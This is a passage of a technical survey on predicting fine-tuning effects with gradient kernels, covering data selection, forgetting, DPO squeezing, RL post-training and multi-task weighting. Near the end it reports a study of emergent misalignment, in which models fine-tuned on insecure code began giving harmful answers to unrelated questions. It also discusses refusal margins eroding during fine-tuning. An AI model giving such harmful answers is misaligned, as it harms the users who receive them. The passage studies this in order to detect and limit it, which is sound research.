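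### An approximation from forward passes

Ren and colleagues avoid backpropagation altogether. They start from the split into a readout term and a backbone term. The readout term needs only the features and the predicted probabilities, which a forward pass provides. The backbone term is harder to compute because it contains the feature kernel K_g, which they simplify in two ways.

Language models consist of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. A change in one block can therefore reach the end of the network directly, through these additions, or through any combination of later blocks. With m later blocks, there are 2ᵐ routes. Ren and colleagues keep only the direct route. In a model with 24 blocks, the first block has more than eight million routes, so all but one are dropped. The dropped routes are part of the first-order gradient, so smaller steps do not reduce the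 error.

They also treat each block as a single matrix applied to its normalised input. The kernel of such a matrix is the inner product of its two inputs times the identity. Adding up the blocks gives K_g ≈ S I, where S is the sum of the inner products between the two contexts' hidden states, plus a count of matching tokens in the contexts. (The count hardly affects the rankings.) The approximation is then

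change in log π(y_o) ≈ η [ (q_o · q_u)(g(x_o) · g(x_u)) + S (Wᵀq_o) · (Wᵀq_u) ]

The first product is the readout channel and the second is the backbone channel. As before, each q is the one-hot vector for the target token minus the vector of predicted probabilities.

The two channels can have opposite signs. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, q_o = (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and training B gives q_u = (−0.6, 0.8, −0.2). The readout channel is proportional to q_o · q_u = −0.18, so it makes A less likely. Suppose A and B are near-synonyms whose rows in W have length 1 and an inner product of 0.9, while C's row has length 1 and is perpendicular to both. Then (Wᵀq_o) · (Wᵀq_u) = 0.018. If the hidden states have the same positive inner product s at the readout and at each of 24 blocks, the readout channel contributes −0.18s and the backbone channel contributes 24 × 0.018s = 0.432s, so training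 B makes A more likely overall.

For separate heads, the same simplification would give K_zh ≈ S W_z W_hᵀ, so perpendicular heads would show no transfer. But in the earlier example, where the feature kernel had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the heads were perpendicular and the cross-task kernel was 3, so the approximation is risky for separate heads.

### Why the approximation may need a warm-up

Before any fine-tuning, the approximation can give the right magnitude but the wrong sign. Ren and colleagues compared it with exact gradient products for updates on GSM8K and observations on MMLU. The rank correlation was 0.878 for absolute values but nearly zero for signed values. In a 24-block model, the signs of the backbone channel became less accurate as the calculation included blocks further from the output, and with all blocks included they were about as accurate as chance.

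About 100 updates on data like the planned training data, less than 1% of the run, fixed much of this. Sign agreement for the backbone channel rose to nearly 70% with all 24 blocks, and was around 90% for the largest interactions. Agreement then stayed stable for the rest of the run. Ren and colleagues do not know why so little training helps, but they suggest that many routes partly cancel at first, and that the early updates reorganise the network locally before it learns much of the task.

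The warm-up examples can differ from the examples being scored. But the resulting kernel is the one at the updated weights, so an exact gradient product is better for predicting the first step.

### Retrieval and data selection

In the translation-retrieval test described earlier, one pool held four translations of each of 50 GSM8K problems, and another held four translations of each of 40 MMLU questions on biology and medicine. The table gives the share of correct translations among the top four candidates. HyperINF is an influence-function method that uses gradients and approximates the curvature of the loss.

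| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| LESS | 0.469 | 0.140 | 0.188 | 0.140 | 0.319 | 0.355 |
| HyperINF | 0.694 | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.450 | 0.606 | 0.645 |
| Readout channel | 0.488 | 0.445 | 0.450 | 0.689 | 0.506 | 0.830 |
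| Both channels | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.745 | 0.625 | 0.930 |

Adding the backbone channel helped in all six cases, and the two channels together beat every other method except HyperINF on MMLU with the smallest model. However, finding a translation only tests relatedness, so it does not show that training on the retrieved example would help.

In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues ranked GSM8K training problems, fine-tuned on the highest-ranked 1%, 5% or 10%, and measured accuracy on the test problems. The GPU hours cover only scoring the training problems.

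| Model | Method | 1% | 5% | 10% | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Random | 0.646 | 0.610 | 0.608 | none |
| | LESS | 0.639 | 0.587 | 0.597 | 2.65 |
| | Readout channel | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.631 | 0.09 |
| | Both channels | 0.654 | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random | 0.229 | 0.295 | 0.326 | none |
| | LESS | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.330 | 4.16 |
| | Readout channel | 0.202 | 0.307 | 0.348 | 0.12 |
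| | Both channels | 0.202 | 0.313 | 0.341 | 3.12 |

At 5%, the two channels together scored highest in both models. For Qwen, though, the comparison with random choice overstates the gain, because training on a random 5% made the model slightly worse. Qwen scored 0.619 before fine-tuning, and the best 5% added less than two points. Training on 69 random problems gave 0.646, better than training on the 348 highest-ranked ones.

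Llama started at 0.107 and had far more room to improve. On Llama, both channel methods did worse than random selection at 1%. In both models, the backbone channel improved results slightly at 5% and worsened them slightly at 10%. The readout channel alone seems a good choice for a first ranking, since it took about a thirtieth of the time LESS needed.

### Choosing the inputs

The update inputs should come from the data that the model will train on, in the same format. The observed inputs should represent the behaviour in question, and dividing them into narrow groups helps. Xia and colleagues average gradients within each subtask and score candidates against each subtask separately. An average over all subtasks could hide a large gain in one and a large loss in another.

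When a language model's behaviour depends on one decision, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question, the log-probability at that position is more informative than the average over a long explanation. If averaging is unavoidable, the groups being compared should have answers of similar length.

Two control groups make the results easier to interpret: paraphrases or translations of the update inputs, which should show a strong effect, and unrelated inputs, which show how large a value arises without any meaningful connection. The number of inputs needed depends on how much the effect varies. If its standard deviation across observed inputs is five times its mean, 400 independent inputs give a standard error of a quarter of the mean. Token pairs from the same example are not independent, so thousands of pairs from ten examples cannot be counted as thousands of observations.

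### Checking against a measured step

The analyst should check any approximation with the one-step test on a sample of the inputs before using it on the rest. For each pair, the analyst should compute the approximate value, the exact gradient product and the measured change. If the exact product matches the measured change but the approximate value does not, the error comes from the approximation. Ren and colleagues found that the exact product almost matched the measured change, so they attributed nearly all of their error to the simplified backbone.

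The measure of success should match the purpose. Ranking candidates requires a good rank correlation, and choosing helpful ones also requires the right signs, especially for large effects. Predicting the size of a side effect requires a slope near one between predicted and measured effects. LESS cannot meet this last requirement because it uses cosine similarity, which discards magnitude.

Matching the full model's predictions is a poor substitute for these checks. In *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, Shin, Rho and Kang (2026) studied the value of each training example, which is its average contribution to performance when added to different subsets of the data. They proved that a small error in the kernel matrix guarantees a small error in these values, but that matching the predictions does not. In their counterexample, an approximation built from randomly selected kernel columns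 (the Nyström method) reproduces the full model's prediction exactly but gives some examples badly wrong values.

Keeping the leading eigenvectors of the kernel was more reliable in their experiments and made data selection up to 22 times faster. This method needs the full kernel matrix first, so it speeds up later calculations but does not reduce the number of gradients to compute. The warning also applies to distilled kernels. Mahowald and colleagues judge theirs mainly by its predictions, and they say their synthetic inputs play the same role as the selected columns in the Nyström method. The synthetic inputs are optimised rather than random and may well do better, but only comparing individual effects would show whether they do.

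## Predicting what fine-tuning does to other behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its answers to questions that are not in the new data. Once the kernel has passed the one-step check, an analyst can use it before the real run to estimate which answers will change and which training examples will cause those changes.

### Making a forecast

The analyst first chooses a numerical measure for each behaviour to protect. For a refusal, this could be the log-probability of a refusing reply minus that of a compliant one. Log-probabilities are better than counts of generated answers because a count can level off while the model continues to change. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a small model at three learning rates and then told it to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. It disobeyed almost every time at all three rates, but the total probability of the four letters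 fell from 0.201 at the lowest rate to 0.156 and 0.118 at the higher ones.

The next step is to compute the gradient of each number and take the derivative of every training example's loss along that gradient. Multiplied by −η, this derivative is the predicted change in the number after one gradient step on that example. Its sign gives the direction of the change, and its size matters relative to the current margin. Suppose the refusal leads by 3 in log-probability, which is odds of about 20 to 1, and the average predicted change is −0.002 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the lead would shrink to 1, or odds of less than 3 to 1, so the model would still usually refuse, but much less reliably.

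A short run with the real data, optimiser and learning rate then tests the forecast, which is for the lead to fall by about 0.2 after 100 steps. If it has fallen by 0.5, the analyst should recompute the kernel or rely on the measured rate. A second short run on harmless data of the same kind helps separate the effect of the content from that of fine-tuning in general.

### Whole responses

The behaviour to protect is often a whole response, which is a sequence of tokens. Ren and Sutherland extend the one-step equation to this case by treating each position as a separate prediction, whose context is the prompt plus all earlier tokens of the response. If the training response has L tokens, the log-probabilities at position m of the observed response change by

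−η (A_m K_m1 r_1 + … + A_m K_mL r_L)

Here r_l is the loss derivative at position l of the training response, K_ml is the kernel between the two contexts, and A_m converts logit changes into log-probability changes. The change in the observed response's total log-probability is the sum of the changes for the tokens it contains. For responses of 100 and 200 tokens, the full sum has 20,000 terms, but the inner product of the two responses' gradients gives the total directly.

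Ren and Sutherland tested the account on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families. They trained the models on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For 500 of these prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many other responses, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and scrambled text.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised their probability throughout training. Paraphrases, which the model never trained on, became more likely at first and then less likely. Ren and Sutherland explain that each step also raises the probability of responses similar to the target, but that this effect weakens as the error on the target shrinks. The paraphrases then become less likely because all responses compete for a total probability of one. Scrambled versions of the preferred response, which should have a very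 small kernel with it, became less likely from the start.

The preferred answers to other training questions also kept gaining probability, so training on question B made B's answer more likely as a reply to question A. Ren and Sutherland propose this as a cause of some hallucinations. The experiment measured probabilities, so it does not show how often the models would give such an answer.

Responses written by ChatGPT strongly reinforced each other even when their meanings differed, so similarity of meaning is a poor guide to what fine-tuning will affect. The list of behaviours to protect should therefore include some that resemble the new data only in style.

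### Preference tuning and the squeezing effect

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses. It raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. The one-step equation then has a second kernel term with the opposite sign:

change in log π ≈ −η A (K₊ r₊ − K₋ r₋)

Plus signs mark the preferred response and minus signs the rejected one. Each r is the usual cross-entropy derivative, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model separates the two responses better.

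When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on responses the model had not written itself, the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses widened as intended. But both became less likely, and so did all the other responses they had chosen to track. The probability went to the model's own top choices. The log-probability of the sequence made up of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90.

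Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it can be reproduced with a softmax over four options. Suppose the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the probability of D. A gradient step changes the logits in proportion to the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for D. With a step size of 1, the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, and the logit of D falls by 0.99. Because the logit of the most likely option rises most, A becomes more likely relative to B and C as well as D. The table gives the resulting probabilities, along with those from lowering the probability of B or A instead.

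| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Push D down | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Push B down | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| Push A down | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by only 0.008, but A's probability rises by 0.103. The other 0.095 comes from B and C, which were not in the training example. If B is a good answer and A is a bad one, the step has made the model worse.

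To first order, an option other than the one being pushed down gains only if its probability exceeds

(sum of all squared probabilities) − (probability of the option being pushed down)

For D, this threshold is 0.538 − 0.01 = 0.528, which only A exceeds, so only A gains. For A, it is 0.538 − 0.70, which is negative, so every other option gains. Pushing down a likely response therefore spreads probability out, whereas pushing down an unlikely one concentrates it. This is one reason preference tuning often works better on responses sampled from the model itself. Ren and Sutherland prove for logistic regression that the option being pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. In a language model, the kernel also affects where the probability goes.

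The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. ChatGPT and Claude compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on only the preferred responses before DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
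|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The two judges agree on the direction, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Forgetting as overlap

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns tasks one after another. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, analyse it under the assumption that the kernel stays constant. They represent each example by its output gradient, also known as its tangent feature vector, and stack the vectors of each task into a matrix Φ. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into

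Φ = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the strength with which the task's outputs respond to each of them. After training on a new task, the outputs on the old task have changed by

U_old Σ_old O M e, with O = V_oldᵀ V_new

where e is the new task's targets minus the outputs before training. M converts these errors into movements along the new task's directions, and without weight decay it is Σ_new⁻¹ U_newᵀ. The result is then the same endpoint that the closed-form solution gives for a whole run. The advantage of this form is that it isolates O, the overlap matrix. Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two tasks' sets of directions. If they are all zero, the new task leaves the old outputs unchanged.

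Suppose a network has two parameters and each task has one example. The old task's output has gradient (2, 0), the new task's output has gradient (0.6, 0.8), and the new output is 1 below its target. Gradient descent moves the parameters by (0.6, 0.8), which raises the new output by 1. Here Σ_old is 2 and O is 0.6, so the old output changes by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared change, which is 1.44.

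By this definition, a change that improves the old task also counts as forgetting. High overlap therefore means that training on the new task will strongly affect the old one, for better or worse. The analyst also needs the old task's loss derivative to tell which.

### Orthogonal gradient steps

If overlap causes forgetting, one remedy is to remove the overlapping part of every update. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) store output gradients from the old task when training on it ends. During training on the new task, they subtract from each loss gradient its projection onto the span of the stored gradients. The remainder, unless it is zero, still lowers the new loss if the step is small enough.

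In the two-parameter example, the projection turns the gradient (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). The parameters now have to move by (0, 1.25) to raise the new output by 1, which is 25% further than without the projection, but the old output stays the same. If the two gradients were parallel, the projected gradient would be zero and the network could not learn the new task.

The method stores gradients of the outputs because loss gradients nearly vanish on well-learned examples. But blocking updates along the stored gradients also blocks changes that would have improved the old task.

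Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Their method, which stored 200 gradients, finished with 79.5% accuracy on the first version, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training. Both methods reached 92.4% on the last version, so theirs reduced forgetting without lowering accuracy on the last task, but it didn't prevent forgetting entirely. A-GEM, a rival method that stores old examples and uses their loss gradients, kept 85.5% on the first version, and training on all the versions together reached 93.2%.

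Orthogonal gradient descent is limited partly because the gradients it stores become outdated as the weights move. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made the method worse for this reason. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that the method resists forgetting in the kernel regime, but they also find that changes in the kernel matter in practice.

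Storage is the other difficulty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that the memory and the computation per update grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, 200 gradients take up 800 gigabytes. Doan and colleagues reduce the storage by keeping only the leading principal components of the gradients, which helps most when the tasks share structure.

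### Collision and erosion

The overlap matrix describes each task as a whole, so it doesn't show how damage is spread across training steps. A single step that lowers a protected log-probability by 2 does the same total damage as a thousand steps that each lower it by 0.002. Ren and colleagues call the first pattern collision and the second erosion, and they find that the two need different remedies.

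Collision occurs when the model is confident of one token and the training data insist on another. The vector q (the one-hot target minus the predicted probabilities) is then unusually long. Ren and colleagues measure its squared length, which they call energy:

E = 1 − 2π(y) + (sum of all squared probabilities)

where π(y) is the probability of the training token. The maximum is 2. If the model gives another token a probability of 0.95, the training token 0.01 and a third token 0.04, the energy is 1.88. If it is undecided between ten equally likely tokens that include the training token, the energy is only 0.9. Any energy above 1 + δ guarantees that some wrong token has a probability of more than δ, so a threshold of 1.8 selects confident conflicts.

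The obvious remedy is to leave those tokens out of the loss, which Ren and colleagues tried while fine-tuning three models on 50,000 mathematics problems. In the table, "new" is accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test, and "old" is the average score on their four tests of general ability, which cover knowledge, instruction-following, classification and question answering.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, new | Qwen2.5-1.5B, old | Qwen3-4B, new | Qwen3-4B, old | Llama-3.2-3B, new | Llama-3.2-3B, old |
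|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 45.4 | 85.2 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 51.3 |
| All tokens | 70.2 | 37.2 | 89.2 | 53.0 | 76.8 | 47.4 |
| Without energies above 1.8 | 71.4 | 36.8 | 88.5 | 53.6 | 76.6 | 47.5 |
| Without energies above 1.5 | 68.3 | 38.6 | 87.8 | 54.1 | 74.2 | 48.1 |
| Without energies above 1.0 | 63.5 | 37.2 | 79.5 | 54.9 | 62.2 | 45.9 |

The threshold of 1.5 improved the old abilities in all three models by only 0.7 to 1.4 points and lowered scores on the new task by up to 2.6 points. At a threshold of 1.0, all three models were worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning, because the mask removed many ordinary tokens that the model needed to learn from. High-energy tokens therefore seem to cause only a small part of the damage at this learning rate. A related method, which gives confident conflicts less weight, had a larger advantage over ordinary training at higher learning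 rates, as expected if single large steps cause collisions.

Label smoothing limits the energy without leaving anything out. If it spreads 10% of the target probability evenly over the vocabulary, the energy cannot exceed about 1.81.

Erosion happens through many small effects that add up, without any extreme conflicts. Suppose a model should answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, but it is fine-tuned on worked solutions that begin with phrases such as "To solve this". Each solution makes that opening slightly more likely in other contexts too, and after thousands of them the model can start its multiple-choice answers that way instead of with the letter.

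In the mathematics experiment, fine-tuning lowered the total probability that Qwen3-4B gave to the four answer letters from 0.981 to 0.399 when a question asked for only a letter. The share of answers that broke this instruction rose from 11.4% to 63.7%. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.1%, because the scoring also accepted letters found inside longer answers, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of the damage. Leaving out energies above 1.5 raised the letters' probability only to 0.444 in Qwen3-4B, but it helped more in Llama-3.2-3B, where the probability rose from 0.371 to 0.506.

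A better remedy was to train in a different format from the one used after deployment. Ren and colleagues replaced the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" in the training data with "Problem:" and "Result:", and then tested the models with both pairs of labels.

| Model | Labels in training | Letters' probability with Question/Answer | Letters' probability with Problem/Result | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
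| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 0.201 | 0.283 | 70.2% |
| | Problem/Result | 0.321 | 0.163 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 0.399 | 0.388 | 89.2% |
| | Problem/Result | 0.588 | 0.201 | 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Standard | 0.371 | 0.351 | 76.8% |
| | Problem/Result | 0.743 | 0.011 | 76.9% |

The models learned the mathematics just as well, and lost less of their old behaviour in the deployed format. The loss had mostly shifted to the other format, so this method works only if nobody needs the old behaviour there. Much of the drop from the models' starting scores, which were all above 0.95, also remained.

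The separation was much clearer when Ren and colleagues controlled the models' earlier training. They first taught untuned base models to answer multiple-choice questions in the Question/Answer format, then trained them on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B followed the instruction only 45% of the time when the GSM8K training used the same format, compared with 99.5% when it used the other format. Models that have already been instruction-tuned may have learned the old behaviour in several formats, which would make it harder to isolate.

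### Effects on later learning

Fine-tuning can also make a model slower to learn the next task. Ren and colleagues trace part of this to the readout matrix W, because an error reaches the backbone only after multiplication by Wᵀ. They define readout transmission for a task as the average over its tokens of

‖Wᵀq‖² / ‖q‖²

Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to token B when the correct token is A, so that q has +1 at A and −1 at B. If the rows of W for the two tokens have length 1 and are perpendicular, the transmission is 1. If their inner product is 0.9 instead, the transmission is 0.1. When training makes the rows more similar, the backbone receives a weaker signal for telling the two tokens apart.

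Ren and colleagues trained models on about 100 million tokens of PubMed, a collection of biomedical text. Transmission fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, but not for PubMed. Later checkpoints also learned those three tasks more slowly. Restoring the original readout before the next round of fine-tuning recovered part of the lost speed.

Across models, tasks and checkpoints, the fall in transmission had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benefit of restoring the readout, or 0.73 with PubMed excluded. These correlations are good evidence that transmission detects damage in the readout. They do not show how much of the total slowdown transmission can predict, since resetting upper layers of the backbone could bring further recovery. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent observations. Restoring the readout is mainly useful as a test, because it discards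 whatever the readout has learned.

The cause of the decline is not settled. The proof by Ren and colleagues assumes that the readout shrinks in directions the current task does not use, as it would under weight decay. But transmission fell almost identically with and without weight decay. Ren and colleagues suggest that some other limit on the readout's growth has the same effect, but they do not derive one.

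### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning after pretraining trains the model on responses it samples itself. The kernel equation stays the same, except that a reward multiplies each response's contribution. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses the split into readout and backbone terms to explain why this training tends to make a model's answers less varied.

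Tomihari found that the features of different contexts had an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the features of two contexts have a positive inner product, rewarding a token in one context raises its logit more than any other token's in the second context, through the readout term, even if the contexts are unrelated. The model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding them strengthens its existing tendencies.

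If every response earned the same reward, however, the updates would cancel on average, because q averages to zero over the model's own samples. The loss of variety must therefore come from differences in reward or from chance variation in which responses the model samples.

Tomihari tested the prediction by training Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. The probabilities of the first token became steadily more concentrated, and the responses became more alike in meaning and style. Entropy is higher when probability is more spread out, and after one epoch on high-reward data, the entropy of the first token was 1.52, compared with 2.44 for low-reward data. This fits the explanation, although the two sets of prompts may have differed before training.

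Training only the readout first barely raised the reward, but it made the reward rise faster when the whole model was then trained. Tomihari argues that this happens because the readout also appears in the backbone term, so adapting the readout early gives the backbone a more informative signal.

Training on the model's own samples also reduces collisions. Ren and colleagues found that extreme energies were common in supervised training on text from other sources but rare in the model's own samples, because a model seldom samples a token to which it assigns very low probability. This would help explain why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting. However, reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of responses with low rewards. In his analysis of GRPO, Ren identifies tokens in these responses that training should not penalise, because doing so also harms the correct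 responses. Treating those tokens separately improved average mathematics scores in several Qwen2.5 models.

### Where first-order forecasts are weak

Long training runs are the main difficulty. Ren and Sutherland do not need a constant kernel, but they assume that a training example's relative influence on different observed examples stays fairly stable. Ren and colleagues avoid this assumption by recomputing the interactions during training. Their account of forgetting still extends a one-step equation over thousands of steps, an extension supported by experiments rather than proof.

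Adaptive optimisers make it harder to predict the size of an effect. The drift from AdamW's weight decay and momentum does not depend on the current example, so it cannot change the ranking of training examples, but it can make a forecast of the total effect badly wrong. In the refusal example, an extra drift of −0.001 per step would erase the remaining lead of 1 in 1,000 steps. The short run includes this drift.

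Some behaviour appears only late in training, so a short run can miss it. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using models trained on secure code as controls. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others became misaligned with only one.

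On average, these models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they did not differ significantly from the controls. This checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36 of a 40-step run. Stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. However, a shift in probabilities too small to reach significance could have begun earlier.

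With squared loss, a side effect can appear late even if the kernel stays constant, because side effects along directions with small eigenvalues grow slowly. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and another has 0.01, then by the time the error along the first has shrunk by 99%, the error along the second has shrunk by only 4.5%. The task may look almost finished, but a side effect that depends on the second direction has reached less than 5% of its final size. Such an effect could be predicted from the kernel, but only by calculating over the whole run. Generated answers may show the effect even later, because they may change only when one response becomes more probable than another.

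Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant misalignment in one Qwen3-235B run until after step 24, when the model had already learned 96.6% of the task. A pilot run covering the first quarter of training would not have revealed the misalignment. If the full run will continue after the task loss has levelled off, the pilot has to as well.

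## Balancing tasks that are trained together

In joint training, each step follows the gradients of all the tasks at once. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two tasks on their training inputs. With squared loss and small steps, they change as follows:

de₁/dt = −η (K₁₁ e₁ + K₁₂ e₂)

de₂/dt = −η (K₂₁ e₁ + K₂₂ e₂)

The four kernels are the blocks of one matrix with rows (K₁₁, K₁₂) and (K₂₁, K₂₂). The diagonal blocks determine how fast each task learns from its own errors. The off-diagonal blocks are the cross-task kernels, through which one task's errors help or interfere with the other's learning. *NTKMTL* derives the same equation for any number of tasks and uses it to choose task weights.

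### A fast task and a slow one

Suppose each task has one output and one training example, and the matrix has rows (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The fast task starts 3 above its target and the slow task 1 above. In units of η, the slow task's error initially falls at a rate of 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5, and 60% of this comes from the fast task's error. The eigenvalues are (5 ± √10)/2, or about 4.08 and 0.92, and the slow task's error is

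e₂(t) = 0.5 exp(−4.08ηt) + 0.5 exp(−0.92ηt)

If the slow task starts 1 below its target instead, the push from the fast task (1.5) is stronger than the slow task's own correction (1), so the slow task's error grows before it shrinks. The table gives the size of the slow task's error in both cases, and its size if the off-diagonal entries were zero. The table gives the fast task's error only for the case where both tasks start above their targets.

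| ηt | Fast task's error | Slow task, no link | Slow task, starts above | Slow task, starts below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

By ηt = 1 the fast task is almost fully learned and hardly affects the slow one, but the slow task keeps the lead or deficit it acquired early on. Its error then shrinks at a rate of 0.92 rather than 1, because off-diagonal entries of either sign push the eigenvalues apart.

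The training errors all eventually reach zero, so on the training examples the cross-task kernel changes only how the errors shrink during training. On new inputs its effect can last, because the final prediction depends on the initial errors of both tasks.

### Imbalance as a difference in eigenvalues

Errors shrink slowly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so a task whose kernel has small eigenvalues learns more slowly than the others. Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, because the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix, which usually belongs to a fast task, caps the rate.

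*NTKMTL* tracked the largest eigenvalue of each task's kernel on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating the orientation of surfaces. When the tasks were weighted equally, the eigenvalue for surface orientation stayed far below those of the other two tasks throughout training. Most joint training methods also do worse on surface orientation than a separate network does. This pattern matches the prediction, although three tasks are not much evidence.

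The largest eigenvalue is an imperfect measure of how fast a task trains. It describes only the fastest direction, while most of the task's error may lie in slow ones. It also depends on units, so expressing an output and its target in units ten times smaller multiplies the eigenvalue by 100.

### The NTKMTL method

At every training step, NTKMTL divides the batch into n smaller batches and computes each task's gradient on each of them with respect to the shared parameters. The inner products of these gradients form an n × n kernel for each task. If λᵢ is the largest eigenvalue of task i's kernel, the task's weight is

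ωᵢ = √(average of all λ / λᵢ)

The update is the sum of the task gradients, each multiplied by its task's weight. For eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the weights are 0.79 and 1.58.

The derivation multiplies each kernel block by ωᵢωⱼ, which makes the largest eigenvalues equal under these weights. This would be correct if the algorithm rescaled each task's outputs and targets by ωᵢ, but it weights the losses instead. Each weight therefore enters only once, and the speeds become 0.79 × 4 = 3.16 and 1.58 × 1 = 1.58. Their ratio falls from 4 to 2, and making them equal would require weights proportional to 1/λᵢ.

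The main experiments also use n = 1 to save computation. Each task's kernel is then a single number, the squared length of a gradient, and the task's weight is inversely proportional to that length. This makes the method similar to older ones that equalise gradient lengths. It does not use the off-diagonal blocks, which *NTKMTL* leaves to future work.

NTKMTL needs one backward pass through the backbone per task. A faster variant, NTKMTL-SR, differentiates with respect to the shared features instead of the shared parameters. The kernel then requires backpropagation only through the small heads, and a single backward pass through the backbone with the weighted loss is enough. Differentiating with respect to the features is equivalent to replacing the feature kernel K_g with the identity, so NTKMTL-SR cannot account for differences in the tasks' training speeds that arise in the backbone. With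 40 tasks, it trains almost as fast as equal weighting.

The table shows the average drop in performance relative to separate networks, so lower is better and a negative number is a gain. CityScapes contains street scenes, QM9 contains small molecules, and CelebA contains faces.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Equal weights | PCGrad | Best rival | NTKMTL | NTKMTL-SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityScapes | 2 | 22.6% | 18.3% | 5.2% (FairGrad) | 1.9% | 3.8% |
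| NYUv2 | 3 | 5.6% | 4.0% | −6.1% (GO4Align) | −7.0% | −5.4% |
| QM9 | 11 | 179.8% | 118.6% | 38.9% (FAMO) | 56.7% | 30.7% |
| CelebA | 40 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0.4% (FairGrad) | −0.8% | 0.2% |

On MT10, a set of ten robot manipulation tasks, NTKMTL succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 97% for the best competing method (Aligned-MTL), 90% for separate networks and 49% for the basic joint method.

Most of the rivals' figures come from their original papers, which can affect the comparison considerably. *NTKMTL* reran every method on QM9 with a smaller batch and a learning rate that fell more slowly. FAMO's average loss dropped from 58.5% to 38.9%. The average loss of a very simple method, which minimises the sum of the logarithms of the task losses, dropped from 77.8% to 39.7%, well below NTKMTL's 56.7%.

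### Removing conflict between gradients

PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, targets interference instead of speed. It compares the loss gradients g₁ and g₂ of two tasks. If their inner product is negative, it replaces g₁ by

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. It then adds the two results. What remains of g₁ is perpendicular to g₂, so a small step along it does not change the second task's loss.

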